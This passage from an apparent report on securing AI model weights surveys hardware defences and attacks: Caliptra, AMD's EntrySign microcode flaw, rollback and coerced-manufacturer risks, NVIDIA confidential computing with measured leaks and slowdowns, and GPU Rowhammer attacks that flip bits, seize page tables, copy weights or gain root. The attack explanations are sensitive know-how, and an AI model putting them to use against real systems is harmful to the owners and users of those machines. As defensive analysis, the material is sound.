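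OpenTitan, an older project that lowRISC manages with Google and other partners, also publishes its hardware design and firmware. Its first chip is a separate security chip on the circuit board, while Caliptra is a block inside another chip. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can defeat a separate chip's checks by placing a device on the wires between it and the memory that stores the firmware. A block inside the accelerator has no such exposed wires, so it is considerably harder to attack.

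It's hard to tell which accelerators use Caliptra today. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an early article on the project, reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to put it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD to follow soon after. The project's announcements of October 2025 and August 2026 name many companies but no accelerator that ships with the design. AMD (2026) advertises secure boot on its MI400 series of GPUs, and Jon Peddie Research lists a "silicon root of trust" for the MI455X in that series, but neither mentions Caliptra. Membership in the project is therefore poor evidence that a company's products use the design, and a buyer would need to ask about each chip.

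### AMD's microcode flaw

The best-documented recent failure of a signature check was in CPUs. *Microcode* is code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions, and AMD corrects errors in it by distributing signed patches. In 2024 researchers at Google found that they could make the processor accept patches of their own, a flaw they named EntrySign. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) gives the researchers' explanation.

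To verify a patch, the processor hashes the public key to confirm that it belongs to AMD, then hashes the patch to check its signature. AMD used CMAC for both hashes, but CMAC is designed to let two parties who share a secret key detect changes made by people who don't have it. Anyone who has the secret key can change a message and then calculate a correction that restores the original CMAC value. A proper hash function has no key, so it doesn't have this weakness.

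All processors that accept the same patches had to share a CMAC key, so an attacker who extracted it from one chip could attack the others. Extraction wasn't necessary, because the key had already been published. The key in an old first-generation Zen processor turned out to be an example from a publication by NIST, the US standards institute, and AMD kept using it until at least the fourth generation. With this key, the Google team could create false public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and patches that matched a genuine signature, which had much the same effect as stealing AMD's private key.

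Google's advisory on the oss-sec mailing list reports that malicious patches work on Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. It warns that an attacker could use them against SEV-SNP, the newest version of AMD's technology for running a virtual machine in a TEE. AMD rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 for severity and notes that an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine. That requirement is a real obstacle on an ordinary server but a weak one in confidential computing, because the administrator is one of the attackers the TEE is supposed to keep out.

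The flaw matters for accelerators because the H100's verifier runs in the CPU's TEE, and the weights usually pass through it too. Gu and colleagues' test server had EPYC 9004 processors, a series on AMD's list of affected products. On such a machine without the fix, an attacker could take over the CPU's TEE and read the weights before they reached the GPU, while the GPU's certificates and measurements remained genuine.

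AMD repaired the flaw even though it was in read-only code. The company replaced the hash function through a microcode update and changed the firmware of a separate security processor, which now makes sure the new check is in place before the main processor cores can load a patch. Not every boot ROM allows such a workaround. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD gave its customers the fix on 17 December, and public disclosure followed on 3 February 2025. The computer maker ASUS had mentioned the fix on a download page by mistake in January. AMD added the fifth Zen generation to its list of affected processors only in April.

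A customer who rents a server can't install the complete fix alone. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating-system update isn't enough, because the complete fix needs new start-up firmware from the machine's manufacturer. The CPU's attestation report includes version numbers, so a customer can check whether the machine has the fix and withhold data until it does.

CHIPS Alliance had considered this general kind of weakness in its threat model. It assigns low value to any key built into the design of every chip, and expects that value to fall to zero within "a number of quarters", because an attacker can take one chip apart and nobody will notice the loss. An open design would probably have exposed AMD's mistake much sooner, because anyone could have compared the key with the one in NIST's document. Google's team had to reverse engineer the update process.

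### Stolen keys and stolen identities

An attacker who steals a manufacturer's private signing key can sign malicious firmware that secure boot will accept, without needing to exploit a flaw. Measured boot might still detect the firmware, because its hash wouldn't be on the manufacturer's list of reference values. This works only if sound code in an earlier stage takes the measurement and the attacker hasn't also obtained the key that signs the list. Manufacturers should therefore keep the two keys apart.

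If a firmware signing key is stolen, the manufacturer has to stop chips from accepting firmware signed with it. Caliptra's fuses hold a hash that covers several public keys, and further fuses can cancel individual keys, so the manufacturer can switch to the next key on the list. But someone has to burn the cancellation fuses in every chip already in use, and an attacker with physical control of a machine may keep it from receiving the update.

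Caliptra offers an unusual defence against someone at the factory copying the secret that gives a chip its identity. When the chip arrives, its new owner can burn up to two random 16-byte numbers into spare fuses. The chip then derives a new identity from both the factory secret and these numbers, so someone who copied only the secret can no longer work out the chip's keys.

The scheme is weakest when the owner first registers a chip. The owner has to learn the new identity from the chip and can authenticate it only with the old identity, which the thief may already have. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners to register chips over a connection that a remote attacker can't intercept. This is manageable for a developer that installs accelerators in its own building, but a customer who rents them from a cloud company has to rely on that company to do it. Fused secrets also don't protect against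 attacks that steal working attestation keys from a running machine, as some attacks on the memory bus do.

### Going back to old firmware

Old firmware keeps its valid signature after someone finds a flaw in it, so an attacker who can install an older version can bring back a flaw the manufacturer has already fixed. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, raised this concern about AMD's microcode and pointed out that there is a documented way to undo updates.

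Caliptra uses a counter stored in fuses to prevent rollback to older firmware. Each firmware version has a security number, and the chip won't run firmware whose number is below the counter. The counter can't be lowered because blown fuses can't be restored. The specification requires room for at least 64 steps, and CHIPS Alliance expects manufacturers to use them sparingly. Manufacturers can turn the counter off if they prefer to manage versions in another part of the server. The chip includes this setting in the measurements it reports, so outsiders can see whether the counter is off.

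The H100's verifier gets its reference values from a manifest, which it downloads for whichever firmware version the GPU reports. An old version would therefore match its own manifest and pass, unless NVIDIA had withdrawn that manifest or the customer required a minimum version. This is an inference from the procedure Gu and colleagues describe, and they didn't test it. A careful customer should set a minimum version in any case.

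A subtler problem arises when a company updates firmware without restarting the chip, which cloud companies like to do because it avoids downtime. Suppose a chip starts with version A, moves to a flawed version B and then to a repaired version C. A measurement of the current firmware shows only C, although an attacker may have used B to change something that is still in memory. Caliptra therefore keeps a running record as well:

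new record = hash(old record, measurement of the new firmware)

Running firmware A, B, then C gives a different final value from running A, then C. The chip sends this value with a log of the updates, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check that the log is complete. Firmware B could alter the log, but it can't set the recorded value to one it chooses.

### A manufacturer under orders

A government could order a manufacturer to sign malicious firmware and publish matching reference values, or to issue certificates for a device that isn't a real chip. NVIDIA signs the H100's firmware and runs both of the servers that the verifier consults. If it complied with such an order, every check would succeed, since each depends in some form on NVIDIA's approval. A developer mainly concerned about a foreign state faces less risk from a manufacturer in its own country, but customers in other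 countries have more reason to worry.

A second signature reduces this risk. Both the manufacturer and the chip's owner, such as a cloud company, must sign Caliptra's firmware. If the owner's key is in the fuses, the chip won't start with firmware that only the manufacturer has signed. A government would then have to compel or deceive two companies, possibly in two countries. This helps little if the owner signs whatever the manufacturer sends, so the owner has to be able to inspect the firmware, which is easier with open code. A second signature also doesn't protect against changes to the circuits themselves.

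Public logs are another approach. Engineers at Microsoft and KonaSense plan to present a system in October 2026 that records each part of a server's management firmware in an append-only public log. A manufacturer could still sign a special version for one target, but if the verifier accepts only logged firmware, the manufacturer would have to publish that version's hash, where researchers might notice it and ask what it was for.

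### Signatures and quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could calculate private keys from public ones for today's most common signature methods, including RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Its owner could then sign firmware as the manufacturer and forge certificates. Nobody is known to have such a computer yet. The threat to signatures is also less immediate than the threat to encryption, because a spy can store encrypted weights now and decrypt them years later, while a forged signature is useful only as long as chips still accept it.

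If a chip's boot ROM can check only RSA signatures, the manufacturer may have no way to add a new method after the chip leaves the factory. Chips designed now will reach data centres in a few years and may stay there for several more, so manufacturers need to decide whether to support quantum-resistant signatures before a quantum computer can break RSA.

To guard against quantum computers, Caliptra uses two kinds of signature together. Its certificates have an elliptic-curve signature and one made with ML-DSA, a newer method that should resist quantum attacks. For firmware, the manufacturer can combine the elliptic-curve signature with either ML-DSA or LMS, which relies only on hash functions. Using two methods also protects against a mistake in the newer one, which cryptographers have had less time to study, because an attacker would have to break both. In version 2.1, released in October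 2025, the ML-DSA hardware includes protection against side channels.

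## How accelerators keep data from the host computer

An accelerator that has passed attestation still gets all its data and commands through the host. With confidential computing on the accelerator, the host can carry this data but can't read it, and can't change it without being detected. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

### From the virtual machine to the GPU's memory

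The developer's inference program runs in a *confidential virtual machine*, which is a virtual machine inside the CPU's TEE. The CPU creates a temporary key for each one and uses it to encrypt everything the machine writes to memory and decrypt it when the machine reads it back, so the hypervisor can't read the data.

Neither the host nor devices such as the GPU can read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine and the GPU exchange data through memory that the host can also read. They need shared keys to protect this data. When the GPU starts, NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each sends the other a public value, then combines the one it receives with its own private value to calculate the same secret. The host relays the public values but can't calculate the secret from them. It could still pose as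 a GPU and run its own exchange with the driver, so programs can't use the GPU until attestation succeeds.

Both sides then derive *session keys* from the secret. In a study of the H100 presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, Gu and colleagues list 44 of them. Six protect messages to and from the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, and six protect data sent to SEC2, the security processor. The other 32 belong to eight *copy engines*, the units that move data in and out of GPU memory. Each engine has separate keys for the two directions, and for the operating system's drivers and ordinary programs.

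With these keys in place, a block of weights travels from the virtual machine to the GPU as follows:

1. NVIDIA's software encrypts the block in the virtual machine's private memory.
2. It puts the ciphertext in a *staging buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that the host and the GPU can both read. NVIDIA calls this a bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and writes it to the *compute protected region*, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
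5. The GPU's compute cores work on the decrypted weights at full speed.

Results return by the same steps in reverse. The encryption closes a gap that had let researchers reconstruct neural networks by recording unencrypted traffic on the PCIe and memory buses.

The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It adds a tag to each message, a short value that only someone with the key can calculate, so the receiver notices if even one bit has changed. Each message also uses a new 96-bit number, the initialisation vector (IV). In simplified form:

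ciphertext = message ⊕ keystream(key, IV)

The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit, so that combining a string with itself gives only zeros. If two messages had the same key and IV, their keystreams would cancel out:

ciphertext₁ ⊕ ciphertext₂ = message₁ ⊕ message₂

If two messages were encrypted with the same key and initialization vector (IV), an eavesdropper would learn how they differ without knowing the key. Both sides therefore increase the IV after every message. In NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that the same counter stops *replay attacks*, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later. The receiver uses its own count and ignores any number that arrives with the message. By the time the old message arrives again, the count has increased, so the authentication tag doesn't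 match and decryption fails.

A GPU's memory and control settings normally appear to the host as ranges of addresses that an administrator can read and change, so encryption alone would achieve little. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected region of memory and from most of the settings. The GPU also stops compute cores that use protected memory from accessing any memory outside it, so a faulty program can't write unencrypted weights where the host could read them. The server's management controller gets only basic health information, and the debugging port is off.

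The GPU also disables its performance counters because they could reveal what it is computing. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that leaves encryption running but turns the counters back on, which makes it unsuitable for valuable weights. At the end of a session, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the host regains access.

### What the host can still see and change

Gu and colleagues looked for gaps in these protections that a hostile host could use, starting with the firewall. The GPU's *registers*, which store its settings and status, appear to the host as a 16-megabyte range of addresses. The researchers read the whole range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads, roughly 333,000 fields, returned a nonzero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 fields still returned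 a value.

These 1,042 fields contain about 4 kilobytes in total, which is enough for a key but far too little for a model's weights. Gu and colleagues don't report finding a key there, but they couldn't say what most of the registers mean because NVIDIA hasn't documented them publicly. They asked the company to explain why each one has to stay open. Because the scan only read the registers, it doesn't show whether a host can change any of them.

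The researchers then examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver uses the first to send commands to the GSP. The researchers extracted the codes of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit to identify the commands they recorded. The contents of the commands and replies were encrypted, but much of their metadata was in plaintext, including memory addresses, sequence numbers, lengths and positions in the queue. An attacker on the host can use this metadata to follow what the driver is doing. If a command takes up more than one slot in the queue, its length is often enough to identify its type.

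The attacker can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues describe this partial loss of integrity as a possibility but didn't carry out such an attack. The attacker still can't read a command's contents or write a new command, because both require a session key.

The driver also moves small pieces of data to and from the GPU through the GSP. Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 of these transfers during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. Someone who times the transfers can distinguish large ones from small, but learns nothing directly about their contents. No transfer was larger than 4,096 bytes, so together they carried at most 18 megabytes. The weights of a large model must therefore take another path.

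Three of the other paths handle housekeeping, and the leaks there are small:

- **Memory faults.** The GPU encrypts its error reports, but the host can see when a new one arrives. Faults are rare, so this tells an attacker little.
- **Shared addressing.** One command queue is unprotected, and an attacker could point the GPU to a different set of commands. SEC2 checks the signature on each command, so it should reject any that the attacker has written.
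- **Memory wiping.** The host can read the commands that erase freed memory, and it can tamper with the signal that the erasure has finished. The driver might then treat memory as clean too early, although the firewall would still keep the host out of it.

CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, uses the sixth path to carry the weights, the users' data and the programs. This path matters most to someone who wants to steal a model, but Gu and colleagues could examine it least because the software is closed-source. They saw CUDA collect the keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which fits the procedure described above. The rest of their account of this path is informed guesswork, and they rate its security as unknown.

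None of the leaks the researchers confirmed exposes weights or conversations, but they would give a state information about a server's activity and perhaps a starting point for a more complex attack. This is a fairly good result for NVIDIA, with the large exception of CUDA. It applies to a single H100 with drivers from the 550 and 570 series. Newer drivers may have closed some of the gaps, since the researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

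### Differences between generations

NVIDIA's products vary in what they encrypt once data has left the host. The following table compares the protection in confidential mode.

| Product | GPU memory | Links between GPUs | CPU TEE | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | HBM unencrypted, behind the firewall | NVLink unencrypted | Required | General release in February 2024 |
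| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | GDDR7, encrypted traffic | No NVLink | Required | Supported, one GPU per virtual machine |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | HBM behind the firewall, sources disagree on encryption | NVLink encrypted, up to eight GPUs | Required | Supported, tested by outside researchers in 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Unclear | Protected across the rack, according to NVIDIA | Unclear, but the rack includes NVIDIA's own CPUs | In full production, according to NVIDIA |

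Papers disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM, which matters if an attacker has physical access. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the generation after the H100 does. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured speed and didn't check this. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that a firewall protects the HBM, not encryption, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100.

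In NVIDIA's white paper, which the company updated for Blackwell in August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU. They list encrypted NVLink as new in Blackwell, but they don't list encryption of the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). One sentence mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but it is too vague to confirm HBM encryption as a product feature.

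The confusion may come from a different Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, which encrypts traffic to its external memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes. That card uses GDDR7, which sits in separate chips on the circuit board, so a technician could reach the wires. HBM has no exposed wires, so NVIDIA has less reason to encrypt it.

Speed tests aren't enough to establish whether the B200 and B300 encrypt their HBM. Yin and Wang measured 9% lower memory bandwidth on a B300 in confidential mode, but encryption is only one possible cause. Developers should assume that weights in the HBM of either chip are unencrypted unless NVIDIA states otherwise.

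Hopper's eight-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single virtual machine. NVIDIA left the NVLink connections between the GPUs unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. Other tenants can't use those connections, but someone who attached a device to them could read what the GPUs send each other. NVIDIA says its eight-GPU B200 and B300 systems encrypt this traffic.

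Blackwell also allows several tenants to share one set of switches. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines on a B300 server at the same time, and each detected only its own two GPUs. However, software on the host controls how the switches route traffic, and a tenant can't use attestation to verify that software or the routes. Encrypting the links should keep misrouted data unreadable, so the more likely harms are disruption and leaked traffic patterns.

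A newer technique called *trusted I/O* would remove the staging buffer. The CPU and GPU would encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, and an approved GPU could read the virtual machine's private memory directly. This should be faster, and software would have less data to encrypt, which reduces the chance of leaks like the H100's, where software left some metadata unencrypted. But a compromised GPU could access much more of the virtual machine.

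NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of trusted I/O, but the feature also needs suitable CPUs, firmware and drivers. Gu and colleagues found in the notes for driver 590 that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in February 2026.

NVIDIA claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that Rubin will run at close to normal speed in confidential mode, even across a whole rack. Rubin is new, and the tests on Hopper and Blackwell don't confirm this claim. Those tests also didn't cover AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. AMD advertises secure boot, but that doesn't show whether the host can read the GPU's memory. A buyer would have to ask each of these companies about memory encryption, link encryption and the role of the CPU.

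An accelerator without its own trusted execution environment (TEE) may still be usable for confidential work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish accelerators with built-in support from designs that extend a CPU's TEE to an ordinary accelerator. In the second kind of design, something other than the accelerator has to block the host's access to the accelerator's memory.

### How much speed the protection costs

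Developers are more likely to use these protections if they don't slow the model down much. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the protections reduced throughput, the total number of tokens per second for all users, by 4–8% on H100s. The loss was smaller with longer inputs and larger batches (more requests processed at once).

Results on Blackwell vary much more. The B300 figures below come from Yin and Wang, and the B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid. vLLM and SGLang are programs that run language models for many users at once. Each loss is relative to the fastest comparable setting without protection.

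| Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 | vLLM, default | 21% |
| 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 | vLLM, one setting changed | 9% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | 64 | SGLang, default | 39% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 | SGLang, patched | Under 1% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 32 | SGLang, patched | 3.6% |
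| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 32 | SGLang, patched | 14% |
| 8 B200s | Training of in-house models with 41 and 43 billion parameters | – | Megatron | 10–13% |

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran 0.2% slower with it on. Nearly all the slowdown occurs when data or commands move between the host and the GPU, or between GPUs.

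One cause is the large number of commands. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs, and the host has to start each one. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds (µs) per start without protection and 15.7 µs with it. They then ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with eight requests at once, which needed about 185 starts for each step. A step produces one token for every request. The expected delay is:

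185 × (15.7 − 3.45) µs = 2.27 milliseconds

Protection added a measured 2.28 milliseconds to a step that takes 4.51 milliseconds unprotected, so throughput fell by a third. The formula isn't always this accurate. In the researchers' synthetic test, 181 starts added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 µs each.

Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the series of programs once and then starting the whole series with a single command. In the synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.4 to 1.04. Larger batches also help, because the delay per step stays about the same while each step produces more tokens.

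Confidential mode also loses speed because the GPU sits idle while the host's program waits for each copy through the staging buffer to finish. Without protection, the GPU sends its finished tokens to the host while it works on the next step. In the Qwen3-8B test, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% without protection to 57% in confidential mode. The patched version of SGLang moves the waiting to a separate thread so that the main program can continue, which almost eliminates the loss.

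Yin and Wang traced their losses on the B300 mainly to small copies in the other direction. vLLM made six of them per step, and their average time rose from 0.03 to 1.39 milliseconds. These copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost in the test. When Yin and Wang stopped vLLM from trying to overlap copying and computing, throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An unprotected GPU with the same setting was only 1% faster, so most of the remaining 9% loss came from giving up the overlap.

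Yin and Wang tested whether the commands that start programs explained the gap and concluded that they didn't, while Asad and Grunseid treat them as a main cause. The two teams used different software, models and GPUs, so both may be right about their own systems.

Encrypting NVLink slows systems with several GPUs further. When a model is split so that each GPU holds a slice of every layer, the GPUs must add up their partial results after each layer. On four B200s, encryption slowed this exchange from 185 to 156 gigabytes (GB) per second. Asad and Grunseid call this a 10% loss, but their figures give 16%. The exchange takes up the most time while the model reads a prompt, so encryption slows the model most on long prompts with short answers. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight reduced the slowdown to 1.5% and still gave 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

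Loading the weights also takes longer. Yin and Wang's B300 received data from the host at 11.3 GB per second in confidential mode, compared with 55.5 without it. Kimi K3 on eight GPUs would put 175 GB of weights on each, which would take at least 16 seconds to load instead of 3 if all eight could load in parallel at these speeds. The extra time hardly matters for a server that keeps the same model in memory for days. A badly suited loading program can cause a longer delay. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, while a loader that Yin and Wang designed for confidential mode took 8.4.

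A developer with well-tuned software can therefore expect to lose a few percent of performance in normal service and perhaps an eighth in training. Losses this small are a weak reason for an AI company to leave these protections off, although a customer who uses standard software without adjusting it may lose a third or more. These figures are tentative because most of Yin and Wang's come from single runs, and many of Asad and Grunseid's can vary by about two percentage points from run to run. Both teams also work for companies, Phala and Confidential.ai, that probably benefit if confidential computing appears to reduce performance only slightly.

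The relative performance loss may also grow as GPUs get faster, because the path from the host doesn't speed up with them. In similar tests, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. Trusted I/O is meant to fix this.

### Why the GPU depends on the CPU

All of these protections depend on the confidential virtual machine being secure, because it holds the session keys and fully controls the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. The intruder wouldn't need to break any encryption, because the GPU would accept their commands as genuine.

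Attackers can get into the virtual machine either by exploiting its software, which usually includes a complete operating system, or by attacking the CPU's TEE. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of weaknesses in AMD's TEE technology and four of weaknesses in Intel's. TEE.fail, a physical attack, extracted secrets from both companies' TEEs by reading the server's memory bus. A state that can't get past the GPU's defences may therefore have more success attacking the CPU.

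This is why Thiergart and colleagues object to Blackwell's dependence on a CPU TEE. They want the accelerator to control its own memory isolation and to check for itself which code it runs. They cite Ascend-CC, a research design that doesn't trust the CPU, as evidence that this is possible.

Checking the code that runs on an accelerator is as important as isolating its memory. Suppose a developer encrypts the weights so that only the GPU can decrypt them. On NVIDIA's current hardware, an attacker who controlled the virtual machine could still make the GPU run a program that copies the decrypted weights back out. The GPU would encrypt them for the transfer, but the attacker would also have the key. An accelerator must block such programs to protect the weights without relying on a trusted CPU.

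NVIDIA relies on the CPU for mostly practical reasons. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't answer the criticism directly, but they aim for customers' existing programs to run unchanged. Those programs expect an ordinary operating system with NVIDIA's driver, and Intel and AMD had already built ways to protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA could extend that protection to the GPU instead of inventing a separate system for customers to adopt.

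In a typical service, a program on the CPU receives the user's question, turns it into tokens, schedules it with other requests and sends back the answer. This program handles the conversation unencrypted, so it needs protection even if the GPU has its own. Moving all of the program's work into the accelerator would be a much larger change than adding a firewall and encryption.

That reason is stronger for conversations than for weights. The program on the CPU has to read the question, but it doesn't need to see the weights once they are on the GPU, or even before then if the GPU can decrypt them itself. A developer who mainly fears theft of the model therefore has good reason to want what Thiergart and colleagues propose, while a hospital that wants to keep its patients' questions private would gain less from it.

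Until such accelerators are on sale, the GPU's security depends partly on the choice of CPU and its settings. For AMD machines, NVIDIA requires only the older SEV technology and recommends the newer SEV-SNP, which also protects against attacks that tamper with memory. A developer who expects attacks from a state should treat SEV-SNP as required.

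## Attacks by programs running on the same hardware

A customer who rents time on a GPU, or an employee who submits jobs to a company's cluster, can run programs without administrator rights. The system is supposed to stop those programs from reading or changing anyone else's data. Researchers have found that a program can get around this by disturbing the memory until someone else's bits change, or by timing its own work to reveal what another user is doing. Unlike an interposer on the memory bus, these attacks need no physical access.

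### How Rowhammer flips bits

CPUs and GPUs both use DRAM as their main memory. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. To read a value, the memory chip first *activates* its row by copying the whole row into a buffer. Charge leaks over time, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly. GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds.

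Each activation of a row makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a capacitor next to it can lose so much charge that its bit flips, an effect called *Rowhammer*. The attacker only needs permission to read the row it activates, while the row that changes may belong to another user. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites thresholds of about 139,000 activations for DDR3 memory and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. The threshold fell because newer chips pack smaller capacitors more closely together.

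Memory manufacturers responded with *target row refresh*. The chip tracks rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can typically track only about 16 rows in each *bank*, a section of memory with its own row buffer. An attacker can therefore also activate many decoy rows, until the chip stops tracking the row whose neighbours the attacker wants to corrupt.

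### One flipped bit in a weight

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. In one common format, the first bit is the sign S, the next five are the exponent E, and the last ten are the fraction F:

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 01110 in binary, which is 14, and a fraction of 0. If Rowhammer flips the first exponent bit, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes:

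2^(30 − 15) = 32,768

The weight is now 65,536 times too large. Flipping the last fraction bit would have changed it only to about 0.5005. Nearly every weight between −1 and 1 has a 0 as its first exponent bit, so nearly every weight is vulnerable to the same error. A neural network adds up many products of weights and inputs, and one enormous product dominates the sum and carries the error into later layers.

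Each of Kimi K3's four-bit weights can take only 16 values, so a bit flip can't change one nearly as much. An attacker would probably do more damage by changing a scaling factor, because each factor multiplies a whole group of weights.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They found only eight bit flips across four memory banks, but this was enough to cut a model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker had to run an ordinary GPU program on the same card as the victim, with error correction turned off. NVIDIA responded in July 2025 with a security notice that recommended turning error correction on.

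The attack sabotaged the model but didn't let the attacker read its weights. Users would soon notice the sabotage, since the model would get nearly everything wrong.

### From flipped bits to control of the machine

Attacks in three papers presented in 2026 used flipped bits to take over the GPU's *page tables*. These tables are stored in the GPU's own memory and translate a program's addresses into physical locations. A program normally can't edit its own table. But if a flipped bit changes the location in one of the table's entries, that entry may point to another part of the table. The program can then edit that part like ordinary data and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data.

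Hu and colleagues found 379 bit flips in four banks of an A6000, compared with 11 when they ran GPUHammer's code on the same card. They also tested 17 A6000s and eight cards from NVIDIA's newer Ada generation. None of the Ada cards produced flips. Sixteen of the A6000s did, with between 233 and 4,051 per gigabyte, so GPUHammer's result was not due to a fault in one particular card.

A page table entry also indicates whether a location is in the GPU's memory or the host's. By changing this setting, Hu and colleagues could read and write all of the host's memory from an ordinary GPU program.

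In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues achieved much the same on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, by corrupting a higher level of the page table. Secondary reports disagree about which team found 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000. The 1,171 flips belong to GeForge, because Wan and colleagues report more than 1,100 on the RTX 3060, and Hu and colleagues' 25 cards didn't include that model. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) also credits GeForge with the 202 flips, which is plausible, since GPUHammer's total was eight and GDDRHammer's was 379.

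Both attacks reach the host only if the *IOMMU* is off. This hardware unit limits which parts of the host's memory each device can access. It is off by default on many computers.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took over the host with the IOMMU on. The target was again an A6000 with error correction off, and the attacker again started with an ordinary GPU program. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the host memory that NVIDIA's driver uses, because the GPU and driver exchange messages there. The driver trusts those messages, so a compromised GPU can fill them with false values that trigger bugs in the driver and make it write elsewhere in the operating system's memory. The attack gave the researchers a root shell, which means full control of the machine.

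They also used their access to the GPU's memory for three other attacks:

- They extracted secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant cryptography.
- They changed a single branch in the code of cuBLAS, a mathematics library, and cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%.
- They copied a language model's weights out of the GPU's memory.

The last of these is the most relevant to model theft, because an unprivileged program copied another program's weights without a stolen password or physical access to the machine. The change to cuBLAS is also worrying, because checking the weights wouldn't reveal it. Attestation wouldn't help much either, because Rowhammer changes memory after the chip has taken its measurements.

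Lin, Yan and colleagues told NVIDIA about the attack in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its security notice. Google paid them a $600 reward.

### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

*Error-correcting code* (ECC) memory stores extra bits that help the hardware find and repair errors. Tests on the A6000 suggest that it keeps one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit in those 16 bytes or to detect, but not correct, two. Three flips can look the same as a single error somewhere else, in which case the hardware flips a fourth bit and doesn't report that the data is still wrong.

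ECC stopped the earlier GPU attacks because their flips were too rare for two to fall in the same 16 bytes. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, changed this by producing far more flips. A little arithmetic explains how. The memory receives a refresh command at least every 1.9 microseconds, so a 32-millisecond refresh period contains about 16,800 such intervals. GPUHammer activated the attacking row once per interval:

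16,800 × 1 = 16,800 activations

The weakest bits on the cards that the GPUThor team tested needed between 12,300 and 15,800 activations, so GPUHammer could flip only a few unusually weak ones. GPUThor activates the attacking rows 6.6 times per interval:

16,800 × 6.6 = about 111,000 activations

Earlier teams had little success in using more activations per interval. Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the GPU merges many repeated requests for the same row into one activation, and they worked out how to prevent this. They also inferred that target row refresh acts much less often than other researchers had assumed, which leaves long gaps for the attacker. With ECC off, they found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The best attacks on CPU memory reach about 550,000. They took over an A6000's host in about a minute,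 compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

The larger number of flips also explains why ECC fails. If n flips fall at random among N blocks of 16 bytes, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about n²/2N. The four banks that the team tested on the A6000 contain 33.6 million blocks, and GPUThor flipped 57,247 bits in them:

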